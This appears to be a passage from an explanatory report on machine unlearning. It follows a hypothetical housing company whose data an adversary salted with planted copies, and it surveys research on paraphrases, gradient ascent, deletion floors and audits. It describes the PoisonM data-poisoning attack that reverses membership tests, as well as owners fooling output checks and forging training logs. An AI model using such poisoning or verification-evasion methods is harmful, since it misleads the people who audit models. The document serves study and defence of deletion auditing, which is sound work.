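After nearly every deletion, the model gave answers closer to the original when the rewordings had stayed in the training set than when the set had never contained any. It also still answered the reworded questions better than it had before fine-tuning, though less well than before the deletion. In one test on the smallest model, however, the method damaged the model so much that it could no longer answer them. A few results for another model also didn't follow the pattern, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to weak unlearning methods.

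The protective step explains part of this. The "remaining data" include the 50 rewordings of the target, so a method with this step removes the answer while also teaching or preserving it. The same would happen if the company unlearned row 50,231 and then fine-tuned on everything else, including row 8,114.

In a further experiment, the training set contained the targets but none of the rewordings, and the models still answered reworded questions fairly well after the deletion. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning fails to remove similar records from the training data, but this training set had no rewordings to remove. A simpler explanation is that the methods suppressed the answer to one wording of the question and left the answer itself in the model. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) describes the same weakness, and every method it compared forgot less well when tested with its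 broader set of questions. A company that tests a deletion only with the tenant's exact words could easily miss this weakness.

Fifty rewordings per record is also extreme. The adversary in the housing case planted one copy of each message, and nobody has measured the effect of a single leftover paraphrase in this setting.

### When paraphrases help

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that a fact was easier to unlearn from models trained on several paraphrases of it than from models trained on a single description.

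They used 862 facts about 100 invented people, and 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on either one or three descriptions of each fact. Then they removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors, gradually increasing the strength of the removal, and tracked how fast the model lost those facts compared with the others. On their main score, 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and a higher number means the deletion was more selective.

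The models trained on three descriptions did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons when the test used new wording, and in 39 of 48 when it used the training text. The gains were usually modest. In one of the larger ones, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and in one case the score fell from 0.59 to 0.55.

The two studies differ most in what the owner leaves in the training data. Wu and colleagues unlearned all three descriptions at once in one version of the test, and newly written paraphrases of the fact in the others. They never trained the model further on a leftover description, so it had nothing to relearn the fact from. Xu and colleagues deliberately kept 50 restatements, and most of their methods used them.

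The scores also measure different things. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the answer was left, while Wu and colleagues measured how selectively the model lost it, relative to where it started. Paraphrases raise the starting score, so a deletion can be more selective and still leave more of the answer behind. For one model, the average score on new wordings before any deletion was 0.47 with one description and 0.68 with three. If unlearning halved both scores, about 0.24 would remain with one description and 0.34 with three.

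This would also reconcile the paraphrase study with *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), which found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones, both in small models trained on invented biographies and in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. In that work, scores based on the model's probabilities showed little damage from unlearning, but the answers the model wrote were much worse. Wu and colleagues also based their scores on probabilities, so they may have missed similar damage.

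The two studies' results are compatible in the housing company's case. A planted paraphrase of the tenant's message may help if the company finds it and unlearns it together with the original, because the method then has two examples of what to remove. If the paraphrase stays in the data, it hinders the removal. Neither study tested this directly by unlearning two of three descriptions while continuing to train on the third.

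Wu and colleagues also found that facts are harder to remove when they share a paragraph with facts that should stay. In the biographies they used, the score was often close to 0.5, so the model lost the neighbouring facts almost as fast as the targeted ones. The score improved when they deleted everything about a person, or when they wrote the paragraph as a list of separate sentences. Removing a tenant's whole message is therefore easier than removing only her diagnosis from it.

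### Gradient ascent against a copy that stays

Both language-model studies include gradient ascent, but there is broader reason to distrust it when deleted and kept records are related. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10. In most settings, gradient ascent either barely changed the model or broke it, even when combined with ordinary training on the kept data.

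Some attempts to delete ten random images looked successful only because the researchers could pick the best learning rate and stopping point afterwards. An owner without a retrained model to compare with doesn't know when to stop. In one case where the combined method worked, deleting 0.2 percent of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

Part of the trouble is the goal. Suppose that an owner deletes a random set of n records and retrains. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the accuracy on those records, Acc_F, will then be close to the accuracy on new data, Acc_T:

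P(|Acc_T − Acc_F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 600 records, the probability of a difference of 10 points or more is at most about 1 in 80,000. A method that makes the model fail on the deleted records therefore moves it away from the retrained model. The relabelled CIFAR-10 model went much too far by this standard, getting 12.5 percent of the deleted records right, compared with 69.5 percent for the retrained model.

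Copies make the problem worse, as the arithmetic of the combined method shows. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the method minimises

L = (average error on the kept records) − (average error on the deleted records).

Suppose the company uses this method to delete the 600 planted copies and keep the other 50,000 rows. The tenant's message in row 8,114 has a weight of 1/50,000 in the average over the kept rows. The identical message in row 50,231 has a weight of 1/600 in the average over the planted copies, about 83 times as much, and with the opposite sign. On balance, the training pushes the model to get her message wrong, although the company meant to keep it.

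Gradient ascent can give the wrong result even with equal weights. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues constructed an example with 14 points, four of which have the same position and label. The owner wants to delete two of those four. Retraining leaves the other two in place, and the best dividing line between the classes gets 11 of the 12 remaining points right. With gradient ascent, the two deleted points cancel the two kept ones, so the method behaves as if all four were gone and chooses a line that gets only 10 of the 12 right. Further training on the kept data doesn't always fix this, because the model can be stuck at a solution that small steps cannot improve.

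For simple models, when the deleted and kept records are correlated, the combined method can provably move the model in the opposite direction from retraining. When it does, every step makes the model a worse approximation of the retrained one, and the owner would do better to leave the model unchanged.

Radić and colleagues identify a limit on any method that uses only the model and the records to be deleted. Two different datasets can produce the same model but need different results after a deletion. Suppose a program learns only a list of the different messages it has seen. It produces the same list whether its training file contains the boiler message once or, because someone planted a copy, twice. After the company deletes one row, the message should disappear from the list in the first case and stay in the second, but the company can't tell from the list which case applies. It therefore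 needs its table of sources for the deletion itself as well as for any later dispute.

### Remedies for language models

Xu and colleagues propose a way to remove similar records without having to find them. The owner writes new paraphrases of the target, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, and unlearns the target and the paraphrases together. The noise is meant to spread the forgetting to other ways of saying the same thing. A further term protects the model's behaviour on the remaining data, so the total to minimise is

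L = α₁L_target + α₂L_paraphrases + α₃L_KL,

where the α values set the weight of each part. Noise alone didn't work well, because the result depended heavily on how much the researchers added.

With this method, the models answered the reworded questions about as poorly as they had before training on the data. Their scores on a general common-sense test were almost the same as after ordinary unlearning.

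*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests a related idea on the language model Qwen3.5-27B, adding supporting facts rather than paraphrases to the set to be unlearned. If a model knows that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's brother, for instance, it may still work out who Carla's mother is after the owner has deleted that fact. With 236 examples in both conditions, the choice of supporting facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167 under all five unlearning methods. However, the score for nearby knowledge that the model should have kept fell under every method, including from 0.857 to 0.745 under plain gradient ascent.

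Both remedies go further than retraining, because they also try to remove what the model learned from related records that stay in the data. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats matching a retrained model and removing knowledge more broadly as separate goals. The company should choose between them before it chooses a method. The broader goal suits a request from the tenant who wants her message gone in every form, but not one from the adversary.

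### Choosing a method

For the topic model, the company should remove every copy it has decided to delete, then retrain. The model is small, and no approximate method in these experiments did as well as retraining. The reply-drafting model may need less retraining than it seems. If the company built it by fine-tuning a ready-made language model that was never trained on the charity's file, it can repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the ready-made model. An owner who trained a large model from scratch may have to use an approximate method, and should check for the signs of failure below.

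| Method | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the named copies | A full training run | The model still does as well on the deleted records as on its training data, because the originals remain |
| Retraining without copies and originals | A full training run and the loss of genuine records | The model does clearly better on the deleted records than on comparable new ones, so the search probably missed some copies |
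| Fisher forgetting | Little computation | Nothing measurable changes, or accuracy drops everywhere |
| Relabelling | A short round of training | Accuracy on test data falls towards guessing |
| Relabelling, then fine-tuning | A longer round of training and a few points of accuracy | Accuracy on the deleted records recovers and exceeds accuracy on test data |
| Gradient ascent, with or without training on kept data | From a few steps to a sizeable share of retraining | The model barely changes, breaks, or starts to misjudge originals that should have stayed |
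| Unlearning with added paraphrases or supporting facts | Extra text to write and more training | The model gets worse on related records that nobody asked to delete |

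## Showing that a deletion was carried out

Suppose the housing company gave in to the adversary's demand by deleting the 600 planted copies and retraining its topic model from scratch on the other 50,000 messages. A week later, the adversary writes that the new model sorts 570 of the 600 messages correctly and calls this proof that the company never deleted anything. The test result is genuine, even though the company deleted all 600 copies.

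### Two meanings of deletion

The company claims that the planted rows no longer contribute to the model, but the adversary tested whether the model still handles the content of those rows. Retraining from scratch without those rows makes the company's claim true by definition. The retrained model still learns the content, however, because the advice office's originals stay in the file.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have used "unlearning" for two aims. They propose "untraining" for removing the contribution of particular records, and would keep "unlearning" for removing everything that those records are examples of. If D is the training set, S is the set of records in the request, and S_full is the set of all records in D with the same content, untraining should produce a model that matches one trained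 on D without S, and unlearning should produce a model that matches one trained on D without S_full. In practice the two coincide only if the request covers all of S_full. They differ for the adversary's request, which covers 600 of the at least 1,200 rows with that content.

Their paper also explains why retraining can leave a model almost unchanged. A record's memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i).

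Suppose 96 percent of models trained on the enlarged file would sort a certain boiler message correctly, and 95 percent would still do so if trained without row 50,231. The row's score is the difference, 0.01, which is small because the models can learn the same thing from row 8,114. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that for records with very low scores, the unchanged model is already close to a retrained one. The company has therefore paid for a full training run to get a model that looks like the one it already had.

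Xu and colleagues pursue the broader aim of removing shared influence too, arguing that an adversary might otherwise learn about the deleted record from those that remain. This is a good argument when a tenant asks for her own message to be deleted. She wants the model to stop revealing her illness, whichever row the model learned it from.

Xu and colleagues measure influence by the information that a record and a model share. This measure gives the adversary a poor argument, because shared information shows that the content is in the model but not which rows put it there. A model trained on the charity's file a year before anyone copied it would share the same information with the copies, which couldn't have influenced it because they didn't exist yet.

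### The deletion floor

Whoever judges the dispute needs to know how well an honestly retrained model would do on the deleted messages. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, by Polat, Kurban and colleagues, gives this quantity a name. The deletion floor is the error that a model retrained without a record is expected to make on that record:

Φ = average of ℓ(f(x_f), y_f) over retrained models f,

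where x_f is the deleted record, y_f is its correct answer and ℓ measures the error.

A similar record that stays in the data can keep the floor low. If x_r is that record and y_r its answer, then for any retrained model

|f(x_f) − y_f| ≤ |f(x_r) − y_r| + |f(x_f) − f(x_r)| + |y_r − y_f|.

The three terms are the model's error on the remaining row, the difference between its two predictions, and the difference between the two correct answers. For an exact copy with the same label, the last two are zero. The model's error on the deleted row then equals its error on the remaining copy, which is usually small because the model trained on it.

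Polat and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with 90 families of closely related records and 160 isolated records. They deleted one member of a family, retrained the model, and divided its squared error on the deleted record by the original model's average squared error on test data. When the deleted record had no relatives, the median ratio over 300 trials was 0.326. It fell to 0.041 with one relative left in the data and to 0.020 with 15, so the first relative accounted for most of the drop. Adding a second member to every family also increased the dataset from 250 records to 340, which may explain part of the drop. But the error on deleted isolated records stayed higher throughout, which suggests that the relatives mattered.

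The company could try to satisfy the adversary by making the model fail on the 600 messages, but it could then no longer claim to match retraining closely. If errors range from 0 to 1 and the small allowance δ is zero, a certified method guarantees that the edited model's expected error is at most e^ε · Φ. Raising the error from a floor of Φ = 0.1 to 0.5 therefore requires e^ε ≥ 5, which means ε must be at least log 5, or about 1.61. Under a much stricter guarantee of ε = 0.1, the expected error could rise only to about 0.11.

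A high error on deleted records can be misleading. In a test on 44,344 crystal structures, Polat and colleagues trained a model to predict a physical property of each crystal, then deleted 200 records one at a time by several methods. Gradient ascent left a median error of 3.08 times the floor on the deleted records and raised the error on test data by 8.3 percent. Measured against the floor, it was the furthest from retraining, although it seemed to forget the most. The original model, with nothing deleted, had a median error of 0.93 times the floor, so it would have been hard to tell an owner who did nothing from one who retrained.

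A deletion can have an effect even when the floor is low. Polat and colleagues compared two versions of the crystal model on the same 200 deletions. In 104 cases, the more flexible version predicted the deleted record more accurately after retraining, even though the deletion had changed its prediction more than the other version's. They recommend reporting both the error after retraining and the change in the prediction.

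### Deleting one of two identical records

Ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large weights, is simple enough for an exact calculation. Polat and colleagues show that the error on a record after its deletion is

r_after = r_full / (1 − h).

Here r_full is the error of a model trained on all the records, with the penalty adjusted slightly because the deletion will remove one record. The leverage h, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the record pulls the model's prediction for it towards its label.

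The result for two identical rows follows from this formula. Write a for the record's list of features and N for the matrix that summarises the other rows and the penalty. Let t = aᵀN⁻¹a, which is large if the record is unlike the others. The leverage of a record that appears only once is t / (1 + t), which gets close to 1 for a very unusual record, so deleting it can multiply the error many times over. If the record appears twice, the matrix for the full data is N + 2aaᵀ, and the standard formula for inverting such a matrix gives

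h = t / (1 + 2t) < 1/2.

So 1 − h is greater than 1/2, and deleting one of the two rows less than doubles the error.

Suppose the company uses ridge regression to score how urgent a repair is. One tenant's message is very unusual, with t = 9, and a model trained without it would score it wrong by 1 point. The table shows the effect of deleting one row.

| Rows with this message | Leverage of each row | Error before deletion | Error after deleting one row |
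|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Deleting the only copy makes the error ten times larger. If there are two copies, deleting one raises the error from 0.05 to 0.10, the same error the model would have had if nobody had planted a copy. The company can't do better by retraining more carefully, since 0.10 is the correct result.

The topic model is a neural network, not a ridge regression, so the formula doesn't hold exactly and the company can't use the factor of two as a guarantee. But the calculation shows that even a very unusual message stays predictable if one copy remains.

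### What outside tests can show

An accuracy score isn't very informative until it is compared with the floor. Membership inference can't distinguish a deleted row from an exact copy that remains. If the adversary paraphrased the copies, testing on the paraphrases would be somewhat more informative, because only the deleted rows had that exact wording.

A marker can provide a fair test if it appeared only in the deleted rows. Suppose the adversary added "violet teaspoon" only to the planted copies. Retraining should then remove the response, and if the model still files such messages under "parking", the company should explain why. Before discussing the result, the company should ask which rows contained the marker, because the model would still respond to it if the originals were marked too.

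Xu and colleagues rebuild deleted images from the model's parameters, which can reveal parts of a record that a "member" or "non-member" result would miss. But leftover copies cause the same problem for this method, and outsiders who can only query the model can't use it because they don't have the parameters.

Slightly changing the deleted record gives another test. *The Unseen Threat*, by Hsu and colleagues, describes models that pass the usual checks on the deleted images but still recognise altered versions that a retrained model gets wrong. They call this residual knowledge and measure it with the ratio

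r = P(edited model is correct on x′) / P(retrained model is correct on x′),

where x′ is a random small change to the deleted record. If the edited model recognises 80 of 100 altered versions and the retrained one recognises 50, the ratio is 1.6, which suggests that some trace of the record remains. On CIFAR-10, more than 7 percent of the deleted images showed residual knowledge under changes too small for a person to notice.

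This test works well with planted copies because the originals help both the model being tested and the comparison model, so an honest retraining should give a ratio close to 1. However, someone has to train the comparison model, which owners who use approximate methods want to avoid. Two honestly retrained models will also give different outputs for some altered inputs by chance, so the tester should train several comparison models.

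None of these tests can rule out that a dishonest owner changed only the model's answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) fooled such output checks about 97 percent of the time without changing what the model had learned internally. They propose comparing the model's internal responses before and after a deletion. Planted copies would probably make that check unreliable too, because it relies on a change specific to the deleted records, and an honest deletion of one copy may cause hardly any.

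An auditor can also test the deletion method instead of a single deletion. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a set of candidate batches of records and add a random half of them to the training data.
2. Train a model, then use the method to delete that half.
3. Guess from the resulting model which batches were in the deleted half and which the model never saw.
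4. Repeat this several times and convert the share of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

If the method works well, the guesses should be little better than chance. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small bounds, while methods without one, such as gradient ascent and further training on the kept data, often had bounds above 50 or 60. A factor of e^50 has 22 digits, so those methods were very far from matching retraining. A small bound doesn't prove that a method works, since a better auditor might guess more accurately. The candidate batches should also have no copies in the rest of the data, or the model will look much the same whichever half the auditor picks.

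### Planted text that misleads membership tests

An adversary can also prepare the data so that a later membership test gives the wrong result. Mangaokar and colleagues developed such an attack, called PoisonM, for language models, so it would be more relevant to the company's reply-drafting model than to its topic model.

Under a broad definition of membership, a text counts as a member if the training data contain it or a close neighbour. A neighbour might be any text that shares a sequence of seven words or word pieces with it. By this definition, the tenant's message is still a member after the company deletes row 50,231, because row 8,114 remains.

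PoisonM exploits the difference between this definition and what the tests respond to. To make an absent target text look present, the adversary takes one of its neighbours and replaces one word piece at a time until the result no longer counts as a neighbour. Each replacement keeps the model's internal response as close as possible to its response to the target. Training on the result raises the target's membership score, although the data contain neither the target nor any neighbour. To make a present text look absent, the adversary swaps its neighbour for an altered one that barely meets the definition and has little effect on the test.

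Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter language model on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 test records, and held out another 500. They used one altered text to hide each member and ten to make each non-member look like a member. The table gives the AUC on a dataset of personal information, using the seven-piece definition of a neighbour.

| Membership test | Without poisoning | With PoisonM |
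|---|---|---|
| Error on the text | 0.587 | 0.252 |
| Error adjusted for how compressible the text is | 0.564 | 0.375 |
| Error compared with another model's | 0.647 | 0.089 |

The tests were weak even before the attack, given that guessing scores 0.5. Under the attack, their results were mostly reversed, with members identified as non-members and vice versa. A method that combines the tests to judge a whole dataset also gave reversed results.

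The most accurate test on clean data became the least accurate under attack, and a theorem in the paper explains why this can happen. Define a test's advantage as its average score for members minus its average score for non-members. Then

advantage without poisoning + advantage with poisoning ≤ δ*,

where δ* measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the ones they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero, and a test with an advantage of 0.2 on clean data has an advantage of at most −0.2 under attack. A more sensitive test gives the adversary more to exploit.

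In the housing case, someone could plant texts that share no long phrase with a tenant's message. The company's search for copies might miss them, and a membership test could still return "member" after the company had deleted both her rows. Covering all 600 messages at ten texts each would take 6,000 planted texts, which the company would be more likely to notice. Mangaokar and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so the attack may work differently on a model trained from scratch.

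### Judging the procedure instead of the model

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can verify a deletion by examining only the model's parameters. They compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent you identical bricks, and one wants hers back while the other's is still in a drawer. You could give her the brick from the drawer and leave the castle as it is, and nobody could tell from the castle whether you had returned the right one.

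The same ambiguity can arise without exact copies, because different datasets can produce almost the same model. At each step, training changes the parameters by an average over a small batch of records:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where η sets the size of the step and the gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest. Two different batches can have nearly the same average. If so, the final parameters can't show which one the owner used.

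A training log may not prove that a record was deleted, because a dishonest owner could fake it. The log contains the parameters saved at many points in training and the batches used in between, so a checker can recompute some of the steps. The owner can take the genuine log from the original training and, for each batch that contains the deleted record, look for a substitute batch without it that gives nearly the same step, and write that into the log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that an owner can credibly claim only to have used a particular procedure, and that an outsider has to be able to audit it.

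Later work disputes how easy forging is. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, note that even honest recomputation doesn't give exactly the same numbers, because computers round off and may add numbers in a different order. They measured this noise and found that existing forging methods often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful checker would notice. They report that Baluta and colleagues think a checker should accept no error at all, but they consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly drawn record is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data.

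Planted copies are an exception to these reassuring results. Rows 8,114 and 50,231 have the same gradient at every step, so a dishonest company could replace one with the other in its log without causing any error. Suliman and colleagues require a forged batch to differ from the genuine one in at least one example, so swapping identical messages wouldn't count as forging under their rules. If the program uses every row once per pass, an auditor could still catch a crude swap by checking whether row 8,114 appears twice in the same pass.

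*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the whole procedure provable. The owner first publishes cryptographic fingerprints, called commitments, that fix the dataset and the model without revealing them. After a deletion, the owner retrains and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the new model came from the committed data with the deleted records masked out. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the tenants' messages. The method selects training batches using randomness that outsiders can verify, so the owner can't choose convenient ones.

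But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a copy of the deleted record remains, the record's influence persists however the method selects batches. They add a second proof, which compares the deleted record's effect on the model with that of each record in a batch and flags any record whose effect is too similar. In the housing case, it would flag the advice office's originals. That would confirm that copies exist, but not that the company cheated, and someone would still have to decide whether the originals should stay.

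### Evidence the company can offer

The charity's original file is the company's best evidence against the accusation, because it never contained the planted copies. The company, an auditor or the adversary can train new models on it and test them on the same 600 messages. Suppose 20 such models, each with a different random starting point, sort between 561 and 574 of the messages correctly. The company's model got 570 right in the adversary's test, which is a normal score for a model that never saw the planted rows. If the company's model comes from the same procedure as the other 20, it has only about a 10 percent chance of scoring outside their range.

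This refutes the adversary's inference but doesn't prove that the company deleted anything. The old model, trained on all 50,600 rows, might have scored 572. To support its own claim, the company needs records of what it did:

- the list of rows in the training file before and after the deletion, which should differ by exactly the 600 planted rows;
- a hash of each training file, which someone outside the company received before the dispute began;
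- the program, its settings, the random starting point and the order of the batches;
- saved parameters from the new training run, and a hash of the finished model.

The date of the hash matters because a company that produces one only after the accusation could have made up the file in response. An early hash shows that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the company trained on it. To verify that, an auditor has to repeat the training. The topic model is small, so the auditor can repeat the entire run and check that the parameters agree to within rounding error.

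The auditor should also check that customers are using the audited model. The company could show the auditor one model and serve another, or intercept the 600 disputed messages and return different answers for those alone. The auditor can guard against this by sending messages of their own choosing to the live service, mixed in with ordinary traffic, and comparing the answers with the audited model's.

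Keeping evidence can conflict with the deletion. The old model and its saved parameters still reflect the deleted rows. In the adversary's case this does little harm, because the same messages are still in use. But if a tenant has had her message deleted, an archive of old models would preserve what she wanted removed. In that case, the company should destroy the old models when it no longer has a legal reason to keep them. It can keep their hashes, the row numbers and the record of the new training run.

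### Replying to the adversary

The reply should describe what the company did and avoid saying that the model has "forgotten" the messages, which would be false. It might read:

> On 3 March you asked us to delete rows 50,001 to 50,600 and their influence on our topic model. On 20 March we removed those rows and retrained the model from scratch on the other 50,000 messages. Every row on your list repeats a message that the charity published. We told you on 20 March that we would continue to use the charity's messages, so we expect the retrained model to sort them well. We have since trained 20 models on the charity's original file alone. They sorted between 561 and 574 of the 600 messages correctly, and the retrained model you tested sorted 570. These figures do not prove that we removed the rows. An independent auditor has our training files, program and log, and has held a hash of the new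 training file since 20 March. We will send you the auditor's findings. If your test used a marker, please tell us which rows contained it. Anyone who wrote one of these messages can ask us to delete every copy of it.

The company should send the logs to the auditor, not the adversary, who could use them to study other people's records. Its letter should not guess at motive. The letter depends on the company having said in March that the originals would stay. If it instead promised to remove "all trace" of the messages, the adversary can fairly complain about the promise, even though the deletion was genuine.

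A tenant should get a different reply. The company can tell her that it deleted both rows, retrained the model and found no other copies, and it should describe how it searched. It should also warn her that the model will probably still sort a message like hers correctly, because other tenants have written about similar problems.

If the company used an approximate method on its reply-drafting model, it can't claim to have retrained it. Polat and colleagues suggest reporting the error on the deleted record for the original, edited and retrained models, along with how much the predictions changed and how well the edited model still works on other data. The original model serves as a control. If the edited model gives the same answers as the original, the company needs other evidence that the edit had any effect. A company that can't afford a retrained model for comparison should say so in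 its reply.
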